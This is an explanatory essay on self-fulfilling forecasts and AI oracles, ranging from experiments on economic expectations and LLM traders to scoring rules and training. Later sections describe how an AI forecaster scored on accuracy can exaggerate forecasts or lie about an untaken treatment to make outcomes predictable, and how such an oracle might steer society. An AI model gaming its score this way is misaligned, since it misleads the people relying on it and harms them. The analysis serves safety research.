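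A recession forecast would fulfil itself by leading people to spend less. But the experiment measures only the first steps of that process. A thousand people are too few to cause a recession, and they may not follow the plans they reported in the survey.

In 2018 Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber ran a much larger experiment, published in 2022, with nearly 20,000 Americans. They first asked people what inflation they expected, then randomly gave them different information or none. Some learned the Federal Reserve's 2% target or its inflation forecast. Others read the Fed's official statement or a newspaper report about it.

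Before the experiment, people expected much higher inflation than the country had. A single sentence about the inflation target lowered their expectations by more than a percentage point on average, and the full official statement had about the same effect. The newspaper report had half as much effect, probably because people trusted it less. Most of the effect disappeared within six months.

So an official number can change an inattentive person's beliefs a lot, but the effect fades quickly unless somebody repeats the number. Traders would have learned nothing from the same sentence about the target, because they already follow the Fed closely.

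Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Tiziano Ropele (2020) studied Italian companies to see whether changed beliefs affect prices and jobs. Since 2012 the Bank of Italy had told a random majority of the firms in its quarterly survey the latest inflation rate and hadn't told the others. Firms that came to expect higher inflation raised their own prices a little and borrowed more, and they later cut jobs and investment. The information was about past inflation, so this isn't strictly a test of forecasts, but it does show that a number given in a survey can change business decisions.

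Each participant in these experiments learned a number privately and had no reason to think that everyone else had seen it. If a recession forecast reached everybody, a shopkeeper might cut her orders because she expected her customers to spend less, even if she thought the forecast was wrong. That would make the forecast's effect larger. But if everyone spent less, the central bank could cut interest rates, which would make the effect smaller. No experiment on a few thousand people can capture either reaction, so none of these experiments can measure the slope of the response function R for a whole economy.

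### Optimistic forecasts from the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and monitors their economies, regularly forecasts growth for nearly every country. Paul Beaudry and Tim Willems (2022) studied what happens to a country's economy after the IMF's forecasts for it have been too optimistic.

Comparing optimistic forecasts with later recessions wouldn't show how much the forecasts affected the outcome. A war or drought can cause a recession and push growth below the forecast, making the forecast look too optimistic even if it had no effect.

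Beaudry and Willems got around this problem by using differences between forecasters. A *mission chief* leads the IMF's work on a country for a few years and then moves to another, and some chiefs are usually more optimistic than others. Beaudry and Willems measured each chief's usual optimism from forecasts for other countries, then used it to predict how optimistic the forecast for the country being studied would be. This removes the effect of local bad luck, because a drought in Kenya doesn't affect how a chief once judged Peru.

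They found that excessive optimism made recessions, trouble in public finances and difficulty paying for imports more likely a few years later. Debt seems to be the link, since both governments and private borrowers took on more after optimistic forecasts.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a government collects 30% of national income in tax and plans to spend the same share. It expects growth of 4% a year but gets 3%. If it sticks to its spending plans, by the fifth year it will be spending 1.5% of national income more than it collects, and will have added about 4% of national income to its debt. The deficit wouldn't look alarming in any single year. One-point errors in growth forecasts are also common, and they don't cause panic when the IMF makes them.

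This is the best evidence that a public forecast can do lasting damage. The forecast is self-defeating, because expecting more growth eventually leads to less. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the IMF doesn't assign mission chiefs at random and might send the optimistic ones to countries with particular problems. Chiefs also advise governments and negotiate loans, so an optimistic chief could encourage borrowing through lenient advice as well as through the published forecast.

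Beaudry and Willems could detect the harm only because some mission chiefs are more optimistic than others. If every country took its growth forecast from the same AI oracle, and the oracle was always a percentage point too optimistic, governments everywhere might borrow too much. Economists would have no countries with a more cautious forecaster to compare them with.

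## How far do AI predictions already shape what many people do?

For an AI system to affect economies the way the IMF's forecasts seem to have done, many people would have to consult it, get similar answers and act on them. Many people already ask AI about money, and experiments suggest that people often shift their views part of the way towards its advice. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. There is much less evidence that any of this has moved a real market.

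### How many people ask

Estimates of how many people use AI to manage their money vary widely, depending on whom researchers ask and what they count as use. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* surveyed 1,000 adults in March 2026 and found that about 25% used AI for their finances in some way, 11% had researched investments with it, and 5.2% had made an investment based on it. SoFi's *AI investing survey 2026* (2026) found that 75% of investors use AI for decisions. SoFi is a financial company and its figure covers only investors, while Verasight's sample includes people with nothing to invest.

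A Gallup poll of 5,075 American adults in spring 2026 gives a figure much closer to Verasight's than to SoFi's. The 20% in the title of *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026) is a share of those who had sought financial advice in the past year. In that group, 73% did their own research online, and about a third went to a financial adviser. About a quarter of the Gen Z and millennial adults who sought advice used AI, compared with 7% of baby boomers. Only 3% of all adults trusted AI "a great deal" on money.

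People can also pick up expectations about the economy from chatbots without asking for financial advice. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that about four in ten American adults use chatbots to search for information, and 13% use them for news.

### How far people follow the answers

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest on Metaculus, a forecasting website, between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

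ForecastBench, another test, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human score. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus contest, which also showed almost no gap.

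Most people are not superforecasters, so they would often do well to follow a good AI forecast closely, but they seem to move only about halfway toward it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each employee then saw one of two AI recommendations and could revise their choice. Given the same information, GPT-4 Turbo had produced a risky portfolio and GPT-4o a cautious one.

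Eighty-one percent of participants made changes, and those who did typically made about half of the suggested adjustment. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in people's final portfolios. Adding a short explanation of the advice had no detectable effect. The experiment took place in spring 2024, when the models were much weaker, so people might follow today's advice more closely.

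A smaller experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found similar behaviour. In a forecasting game with scripted advice, 69 people gave an estimated weight of 65% to advice labelled as coming from an organisation's AI, and 55% to advice labelled as coming from either a personal AI or a human expert. With so few players, the difference could be due to chance.

AI advice may not change some other decisions at all. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, discussed it with another person, or had no discussion. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Donations depend heavily on a person's values, so we may not learn much about forecasts from this result.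 It does give some reason to doubt studies that rely on what people say they did, such as one by Luettgau and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

To combine reach and belief in a rough calculation, suppose the 11% of Americans who research investments with AI all asked the same model and responded like the Korean employees. If the model recommended holding 10 percentage points more in shares, the average American would hold about 0.4 points more. With SoFi's 75% instead of 11%, the average investor would hold about 2.8 points more. Both figures are well below the 10 points of a one-for-one response, which is needed for several fixed points to exist. But these averages weight everyone equally, and a few large investors who followed the model closely could move share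 prices more than millions of small savers.

AI agents that buy or trade for people could remove the human decision between prediction and action, because the agent acts on its own prediction. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials. In Project Swap, agents exchanged books for 201 people. Participants scored 0.55 on a measure based on their own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable, mostly because the agents understood their preferences imprecisely. In Project Deal, the same bike sold for $38 when the agent was Claude Haiku and $65 when it was the more capable Claude Opus. Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, so they might not notice an agent's mistakes in time to correct them.

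### A public forecast that nobody publishes

Suppose every farmer in the earlier crop market privately asks the same AI model what price to expect, and it answers 7. No newspaper prints the number, and no farmer knows that the others have asked. They harvest 13 thousand tonnes and the price is 8.5, just as if an economist had published a forecast of 7. The forecast counts as public here because the people who decide the outcome know it.

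Small differences between the answers wouldn't change this. If half the farmers got a forecast of 6.5 and the other half got 7.5, they would expect 7 on average and the harvest would be the same. Random variation in a chatbot's answers therefore gives much less protection than it seems to, unless it changes the average.

Bank depositors also care what other depositors have heard, so a private warning should alarm them less than a newspaper story. But once people know that nearly everyone consults the same model, a depositor can learn what the others are hearing by asking it herself. People then coordinate on the model's private answers much as they would on a published forecast.

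Private answers are also much harder to study than public forecasts. Congress could compare the date of the 1927 cotton forecast with the date prices fell. If a model's answers about cotton gradually became more pessimistic over millions of conversations, there would be no announcement whose date or wording anyone could check, and even the model's developers might not notice that they had issued a forecast.

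### Do different models make different mistakes?

People who consult different AI models might still get similar predictions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means the errors were unrelated and 1 means the models always erred together. Spiro gives a typical figure of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

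Averaging three equally accurate forecasts reduces error variance by about 53% if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, but only by about 15% if the correlation is 0.77. A user who checks one model's answer against two others therefore gains little.

Spiro's measure probably exaggerates how much the models share a bias. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. If two forecasters both say 50% before every coin toss, their errors would have a correlation of 1, although neither has made a mistake.

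Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because they offer several wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

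*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Companies competing to build the most accurate model could therefore end up with models that make the same mistakes on the questions that remain hard.

Models that make similar mistakes can still give different advice, as the two pension portfolios show. Two models can both predict that shares will probably rise but recommend different levels of risk for the same saver.

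### What happens when models trade with each other

Researchers have built simulated markets to see what AI traders would do. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a laboratory market designed for human participants. Six traders forecast an asset's price over 50 periods and earn more for smaller errors. The price depends on their average forecast:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

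The only constant price that would fulfil everyone's forecast is 60, which is also what the asset's dividends are worth. But forecasts far from 60 nearly fulfil themselves. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98. Traders who expect prices to keep rising can therefore push them up for a long time.

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 language models. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods.

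| Traders in the market | Runs with a bubble |
| --- | --- |
| Humans (earlier experiment) | 83% |
| All o3, all o3-mini, all OLMO-Think or all Qwen3-14B | 100% |
| All Qwen3-32B | 40% |
| All the same model, for each of the other ten | 0% |
| Six different models | about 50% |

Mixing models did not reliably calm the market. Only two of the six models in the mixed market formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves, but the others adapted when mixed. Gemini-3-Flash always forecast 60 in a market of its own copies. When it was placed with five copies of Qwen3-14B, it began to predict their forecasts and follow the trend. It earned more than they did and made the price swings worse. GPT-5 Mini also learned to follow the trend, but more cautiously, and it dampened the swings.

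The human figure comes from only six markets, so the comparison with people is rough. The change in Gemini's behaviour is more informative. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy has a reason to join a bubble while it lasts.

In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) asked whether AI traders running on different models place different orders. Their markets had 15 traders, five each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The experiment changed only the wording of company news.

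In one experiment, a company announced layoffs. Mistral traders placed 17.5% of the orders when the announcement was purely factual and 57.4% when it included explanations, because they traded far more often while the others traded a little less. Across 30 runs, the traders' combined orders went from 54 net sells with the factual announcement to 55 net buys with the explanations.

In another, a company announced that it was issuing new shares. Changing the wording again altered which models traded, but the changes cancelled out, so the balance of orders barely moved. Li and Bandyopadhyay then tested six new events. Both versions of each event gave the same facts, but the second added one favourable and one unfavourable comment. The comments shifted an average of 21% of trading decisions from one family to another, and 14% when they repeated the test with different wording. The same families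 gained under both sets of wording in only three of the six events.

Mixing models did make one-sided trading less common. After the original announcement of new shares, traders in all-Mistral markets placed only buy orders, and those in all-Qwen markets placed only sell orders. In mixed markets, all the orders were on one side in 4 of 30 runs. The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the simulation held prices nearly constant, so it can't show how far such orders would move a real share price.

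#### Better forecasts, less discovery

Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, looks at what prices reveal when traders have better AI. Suppose an investor learns from a supplier that a company's orders are unexpectedly strong. If her AI has already inferred good sales from public reports, the tip changes her forecast less, so she buys fewer shares in response. The price then reveals less of what the supplier knew. This differs from the earlier work on private research, where people stopped paying for information, because here they still have it but trade on it less.

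In Shimao's theoretical market, prices reveal new private information less precisely when some investors adopt advanced AI. The precision falls from 2.47 to 2.26, and then to 2.07 after everyone retrains on the new prices. But prices also reflect the AI's analysis of public data. As adoption spreads, investors with weak tools learn about 36% more from prices, while the information in prices beyond the best public analysis falls by about 13%.

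Shimao also trained neural networks to trade in a simulated market. As more traders upgraded to a stronger network, the benefit of upgrading fell by 44%, because prices already reflected much of that network's analysis. This could slow the spread of any one model, since the last investors to upgrade would gain the least.

Two tests outside these markets fit the theory. In 58,807 quarterly earnings forecasts for American companies, adding market data such as the share price reduced a simple model's squared error by 0.60% and a more powerful model's by 0.14%. Shimao also gave language models an imaginary private tip about a company's earnings. When the models could see past share returns, GPT-6.1 Sol changed its forecast about 6% less than the older GPT-5.2 did. These tests show that better forecasters rely less on other information, but not that AI has made actual share prices less informative.

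### Evidence from real markets

The clearest sign that AI affects real trading comes from ChatGPT outages. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (Li and Yu, 2025) reports that Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that trading volume and price swings within the day fell during these outages. Outages are useful evidence because they probably coincide with company news only by chance. The result shows that enough traders used ChatGPT to affect the market, but not that it led them all to trade in the same direction.

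Li and Yu came closer to testing that in their own study. They asked ten models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral survey questions about sustainable investing, in which investors use environmental, social and governance (ESG) standards to judge how responsibly a company behaves. They then compared the models' answers with those of human investors.

| Expected return per year over ten years | Human retail investors | AI models |
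| --- | --- | --- |
| US share market | 7.13% | 6.80% |
| ESG portfolio | 5.20% | 6.60% |
| Typical spread of answers (standard deviation) | 4–5 points | 0.7–0.9 points |

The models were more favourable to ESG investing than people were, and their answers varied much less. Li and Yu used settings that reduce randomness, which probably made each model's answers more consistent than those ordinary users get. The settings don't explain why models from different companies agreed.

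They then studied more than 36,000 reports by stock analysts from 2023 and 2024, using software to detect AI-written text. After analysts began using AI, they became more optimistic about companies with high ESG scores, compared with other analysts, and slightly less optimistic about companies with low scores. A general increase in optimism from using AI can't easily explain both changes. But analysts chose when to adopt AI, and those interested in ESG might have adopted it for other reasons. The study also doesn't show that the analysts' recommendations moved share prices.

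Spiro looked for AI's influence on human forecasters and didn't find any. On 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but movement towards the truth could explain this. The test was weak, with only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. It also used the crowd's first forecasts after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, so they had less reason than most people to copy a chatbot.

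### Will people keep responding differently?

People's responses to AI predictions may well stay varied. Competition gives traders a reason to disagree with a popular model, since anyone who spots its mistake can profit by betting against it. Chen and colleagues cite Lopez-Lira and Tang's finding that GPT-4 could predict share returns from company news, but less well as more people adopted language models. If traders act on the same forecast quickly enough, the price adjusts and the next user can no longer profit from it.

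Users also ask different questions, supply different personal details, and don't automatically act on the answers. AI traders may even follow the crowd less than people do. Li and Bandyopadhyay cite a replication of a classic herding experiment, in which language models relied more on their private information than the human professionals in the original study had.

These protections have limits. Competition corrects a share price faster than it corrects households' spending or governments' growth forecasts, because nobody can easily profit from other people's excessive caution. Competition also works poorly if rival models share the mistake. Varying the prompts won't help much if all the models read the same news story, and the simulated layoffs show how much the wording of one story can matter.

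When people weigh an AI's advice against their own judgement, the advice influences them less, but they still end up more alike. Suppose one saver has 20% of her money in shares and another has 60%, and an AI tells both to hold 50%. If each moves halfway to that figure, they end up with 35% and 55%, and the gap between them halves from 40 percentage points to 20.

### What regulators think

Financial regulators mostly treat AI herding as a future risk. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. The Bank also expected AI to make markets more efficient in some ways. In October 2024, the IMF had similarly said that AI could improve markets but also make them faster and more volatile in a crisis.

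The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries, shares the concern about common models. It warns that heavy reliance on the same models and specialised hardware could lead to herd-like behaviour, according to Sharecafe's *Global Regulators Increase Scrutiny of AI Risks*. But The Star's *AI’s growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up* (2025) reports that the board said in October 2025 that regulators were still at an "early stage" in tracking such risks and had significant gaps in their data.

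In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) proposed non-binding guidelines for financial firms and warned that the risks of autonomous AI could "materialise at great speed", according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The FSB has since published a final list of 12 sound practices, according to its website. Guidelines for individual firms can make each one more careful, but the firms can still all sell at the same time.

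In April, the Bank of England was running simulations of AI risks to the financial system, including tests of herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). The Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. In June, Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told other central bankers that "We were surprised this Spring" by how fast AI was improving, and urged them to prepare for more surprises (Breeden, *Agents of change*, 2026).

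Regulators could start by counting how many firms depend on each model, but Li and Bandyopadhyay's results suggest that this count could be misleading. Even when three models are equally common in a market, most orders can come from one of them on the day of an important announcement. To detect this, a regulator would need to know which model each order was based on.

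## What does an AI scored on accuracy gain by influencing the outcome?

So far, AI predictions have influenced people as a by-product of informing them, but training could reward influence. Developers often train forecasting systems by rewarding accuracy. If a prediction affects the outcome, a system can sometimes score higher by making the outcome easier to predict, even if its prediction becomes less honest.

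### The squared-error score

A *proper scoring rule* rewards forecasters most, on average, for reporting what they believe, as long as the report can't affect the outcome. The best-known example is the squared error, or Brier score. A forecaster who gives an event probability p loses (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't. If the true chance is q, her expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

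*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this split to explain what goes wrong. The first term is the forecaster's error. The second is the event's unpredictability, which is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance and zero for a certainty. A forecaster who can't affect q can reduce only the first term, which she does by publishing p = q.

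If publishing p changes the true chance to R(p), she can reduce the second term too. Suppose R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

| Published forecast | True chance afterwards | Loss from error | Loss from unpredictability | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 45% | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

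Only a forecast of 60% matches the event's true chance once it is announced, but the forecaster's expected loss is 0.3 − 0.1p, where p is her forecast, so she does best by announcing 100%. Doing so raises the true chance from 60% to 80%, which leaves her forecast wrong by 20 points. That error adds 0.04 to her expected loss, but the event is now more predictable, which reduces the loss by 0.08. An auditor who checked her calibration would notice that a fifth of the events she called certain never happened, but one who looked only at her average score would think she had improved.

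Other scoring rules distort the forecast by different amounts. Developers use the logarithmic score to train language models to predict text. This score gives an infinite loss when a forecast made with 100% certainty turns out false. Under it, the forecast that scores best here is about 82%, when the true chance is about 71%.

The distortion also shrinks if the forecast has less influence. If the slope of R were 0.1 instead of 0.5 and the fixed point were 70%, the forecaster's squared error would be lowest at a forecast of 72.5%, which would make the true chance 70.25%. Few users would notice or care about an error that small in one forecast.

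### Exaggerating and understating

In the example, the true chance moves part of the way towards the forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) calls this kind of response *drift*. Under drift, a forecaster scored on squared error exaggerates, publishing a number that is too high if the event is likely and too low if it is unlikely.

In Chan's other model, *reversion*, an extreme forecast pushes the true chance back towards 50%, as when an election favourite's supporters stay at home. A forecast of p closes a share 4(p − 0.5)² of the gap between the original chance and 50%. Suppose the favourite would have an 80% chance of winning if nobody published a forecast. A forecast of about 73% would match the chance that results from publishing it, but the forecaster minimises her expected loss by publishing about 68%. The favourite then has a 76% chance, because more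 of the favourite's supporters vote than would after the higher forecast.

In both models, the forecaster biases her forecast to make the result more predictable, but the direction of the bias in one model is the opposite of that in the other. Users therefore can't correct for the bias unless they know how people respond to the forecast. Chan also compared three common scoring rules and found that none kept the forecaster closest to the truth in every case.

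Chan counts any forecast that differs from the original chance as manipulation. That standard is too strict for reversion, where publishing the original 80% would lower the favourite's chance to 69% and make the forecast wrong. A better standard of honesty is a fixed point, a forecast that equals the chance that results from publishing it, but 68% fails that standard too.

### Can a better scoring rule remove the incentive?

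Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the problem extends beyond squared error. For any scoring rule that makes the true belief the single best report when forecasts have no influence, they can construct a gentle response with only one fixed point, where some other forecast scores better than the fixed point. They also show that when the response is drawn at random from a wide class of smooth functions, a forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is almost never both correct and best-scoring.

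For yes-or-no events, they found a partial solution. If the slope of R has a known limit, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best forecast as close as desired to the true chance. One such rule gives a score of e^(50p) × (1.02 − p) if the event happens and e^(50p) × (0.02 − p) if it doesn't. With the response in the table, the best forecast under this rule is 62% and the true chance is 61%.

However, this rule penalizes errors very unevenly. The penalty for an error is over 4,000 times as large when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is a half, so an AI trained with the rule might barely learn to judge even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule offering this protection has the same defect, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

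The exponential rule also still favours some forecasts that would come true over others. For the group of banks described earlier, where 5% and 95% were both accurate forecasts of failure, squared error at least scored the two equally. The exponential rule gives 95% a far higher score. Developers could reverse the rule so that it favoured 5%, but they would have to know in advance which outcome was better.

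Even this partial solution is impossible when a question has three or more possible outcomes. No proper scoring rule can reduce the guaranteed error below a certain minimum, which shrinks no faster than the forecast's influence does. Many important questions have three or more outcomes, such as which of several candidates will win or which range inflation will fall in.

To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random straight-line responses for events with five possible outcomes. They found the forecast with the best squared-error score for 948 of them. They measured error as the square root of the summed squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the true ones. The average error was 0.100, about what a forecaster would get by overstating one outcome by 7 points and understating another by 7. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138.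 The forecasts were on average 0.152 away from the fixed point. Stronger influence tended to produce larger errors, but the correlation was only 0.31.

These responses were randomly generated, not drawn from a real market or electorate, and the forecaster knew each one exactly. The simulation therefore shows that sizeable errors are common in the model, but not how large they would be in practice.

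### A lie that nobody can check

Conditional forecasts made it possible to forecast honestly in the case of the regulator and the troubled bank, but they can create an incentive to lie about the option that nobody takes. Boeken and colleagues give an example with two actions and a decision-maker who picks whichever has the better forecast.

Suppose a doctor asks an AI about treatment A, which cures 50% of patients, and treatment B, which cures 25%. If the AI reports both figures honestly, the doctor chooses A, and the AI's expected loss is 0.25 because the outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss. If the AI falsely gives A a 20% chance, the doctor chooses B. The AI's 25% forecast for B is correct, and its expected loss falls to about 0.19. Half as many patients recover, but the AI's record is perfectly calibrated because the doctor never finds out how A would have done.

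Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy in all such situations, even if each forecast would be correct whatever people did with it. A developer can still do better if she knows what the decision-maker wants or can collect more information than a single outcome provides.

### How training passes the incentive on

All of this describes the forecast that scores best. Whether an AI learns to give that forecast depends on how its developers train it.

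One common method is to train forecasting models on questions that are already settled. *AlphaBet* (2026), a recent example, rewards forecasting agents for a low squared error and applies a small penalty if they break the required format. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small language model on about 50,000 questions drawn from the news, plus 2,000 settled questions from Metaculus. The model couldn't increase its reward by influencing outcomes, because the events had already happened.

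Scoring rules seem to work much as intended when forecasts have no influence. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared models on 965 questions kept out of training. The model trained on squared error had the lowest squared error, and the one trained on the logarithmic score did best on that score.

But training on settled questions doesn't determine what a system will do once people read its answers. Rubi and Johannes compare two habits that a system might learn. It could report the probabilities it has estimated, or it could give whichever answer has the highest expected score. Both habits produce the same answers in training, but they can produce different answers after release. For example, publishing a forecast of 30% might make an event 30% likely, while publishing 80% would make it 80% likely. The expected squared error is 0.21 for the first forecast and 0.16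 for the second, so a system that maximises its score publishes 80%. The habit of reporting estimates doesn't favour either forecast.

Rubi and Johannes think training may be more likely to produce honest reporting than score maximising because honest reporting is simpler. Both require estimating the probabilities, but maximising the score takes an extra calculation that has no benefit in training. Their argument is plausible, but they don't test it on a trained model.

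Developers can also train on events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects about 500 questions a day. AI agents search the web and make predictions at eight in the evening. The following evening, the system looks up the outcomes and uses them to update the agents. Three open-source models trained this way became more accurate and better calibrated.

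One question in *FutureWorld* was whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall between 84 and 85°F, which no forecast can change. If developers trained a widely read oracle the same way on bank failures or share prices, the outcomes would depend partly on how people reacted to its answers, so its influence could affect its reward.

### Training that ignores influence

Even then, the system might not learn to use its influence. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, show that this depends on how training turns outcomes into updates. (They are the Johannes and Rubi of the post discussed above.)

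Suppose that after each event, training moves the forecast slightly towards what happened. If the system starts by forecasting 100% in the first example, the event happens only 80% of the time, so the updates lower the forecast on average until it reaches 60%, where the upward and downward updates balance. Each update treats the outcome as fixed and doesn't account for the possibility that another forecast would have made the outcome easier to predict. Programmers call this a *stop-gradient*, because the calculation stops before it traces the forecast's effect on the world.

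Trial and error gives a different result. If the system tries various forecasts and repeats those that scored well, it finds that 70% scores better than 60%, 80% better still, and so on up to 100%. Treutlein and Hudson warn that several standard reinforcement-learning methods can work like this. But some methods compare several answers to the same question and score them all against one outcome. That should remove most of the reward for influence, because a more predictable outcome helps every answer being compared.

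If several forecasts would each come true if made, the one that stop-gradient training settles on depends on where the system starts, as with the repeated retraining described earlier. The training doesn't choose the forecast with the best score. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than a system that picks outcomes to suit a goal, but if some of those forecasts are harmful, training could still settle on one of them.

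### Hidden incentives

Even if a developer trains each version of a system safely, choosing between versions can bring back the incentive to influence outcomes. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive *hidden* if a system could score better by changing the data it will face but its training doesn't lead it to do so. They built small tests to find what reveals such incentives.

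In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. The program can therefore make a worse prediction now in return for an easier one later. Ordinary training, which adjusted the program after each round, almost never led it to do this.

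Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a program side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, and varies their settings. With large populations, the programs often learned to predict more than 0.5 for the second number, although the scoring hadn't changed. Programs that had made their own future easier scored better when the worst were replaced.

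The same thing happened in a simulated news service, where a program predicted which article each user would click. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the program accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and drove some types of user away faster. These extra effects appeared only in programs that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that an incentive can have no visible effect until a system is good enough to exploit it.

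Because Krueger and colleagues designed the simulation so that recommendations would change users, it isn't evidence that real news services do this. It does show that selection can favour influence without anyone intending it. Moving the programs between environments largely solved the problem in the small tests, but not in the simulated news service.

A company could select this way without realising it. Suppose it releases two versions of an oracle to separate groups of people, and the events they forecast respond to the forecasts as in the first table. One version always forecasts 60%, which is correct, and the other always forecasts 100%. After 400 questions each, the second version would have the better average score about 97% of the time, so a company that kept the version with the better score would usually keep the one that was wrong by 20 points.

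### Could this lead to a catastrophe?

Some AI safety researchers worry about what a much more capable oracle would do with the same incentive. Human life is chaotic, so Rubi and Johannes suggest that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everybody is dead or controlled by an AI. An oracle that tried to maximise its accuracy over all its future answers would have more to gain from influencing the world than one that considered each answer separately. It could, for example, steer people towards easy questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that making the world more predictable could be a good strategy for maximising long-term accuracy.

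An oracle could also do harm with a single answer. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. In their formula for how readers react, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true. But the AI gets its best expected squared-error score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the true chance about 95%. Its expected loss is then 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the accurate forecast of 10%. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) raises the same concern about any predictor scored against real events, because such a predictor could in principle lower its loss by picking among self-fulfilling answers.

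Mathematicians have proved that accuracy scores can reward influential but inaccurate forecasts, and simulations show that some kinds of training produce them. The further claim that this could lead to a world without people rests on argument alone. That would require a system that still pursues its score after training, plans across many answers, and understands society well enough to steer it. None of the experiments described here involved such a system.

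More predictable outcomes can also be better ones. In the earlier regulator example, squared error favoured the forecast that led to every bank being rescued. Rubi and Johannes add that people rarely go along with a prediction if they can see that doing so will hurt them, so self-fulfilling answers will often describe outcomes that readers like. Bank runs, where each depositor does better by joining in, are an exception.

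Critics of the catastrophic argument say that developers can remove the incentive through careful *credit assignment*, which means choosing which outcomes count towards the reward for which answers. If developers never train a system on a forecast that people saw before the question was settled, influencing people doesn't increase its reward. The usual reply is that a very intelligent system could work out that self-fulfilling answers exist without meeting one in training. That is true, but the system would have no reason to choose those answers unless it had also learned to pursue its score by any available means, a habit that Rubi and Johannes think is less likely to develop.

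Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop this objection into a formal proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would train a predictor only to explain a fixed set of data, and never use the effects of its answers to update it or to choose between versions. This would rule out both the trial and error described above and the company's comparison of two oracles. The predictor could still forecast the effects of publishing its answers, but training would give it no reason to prefer some effects over others.

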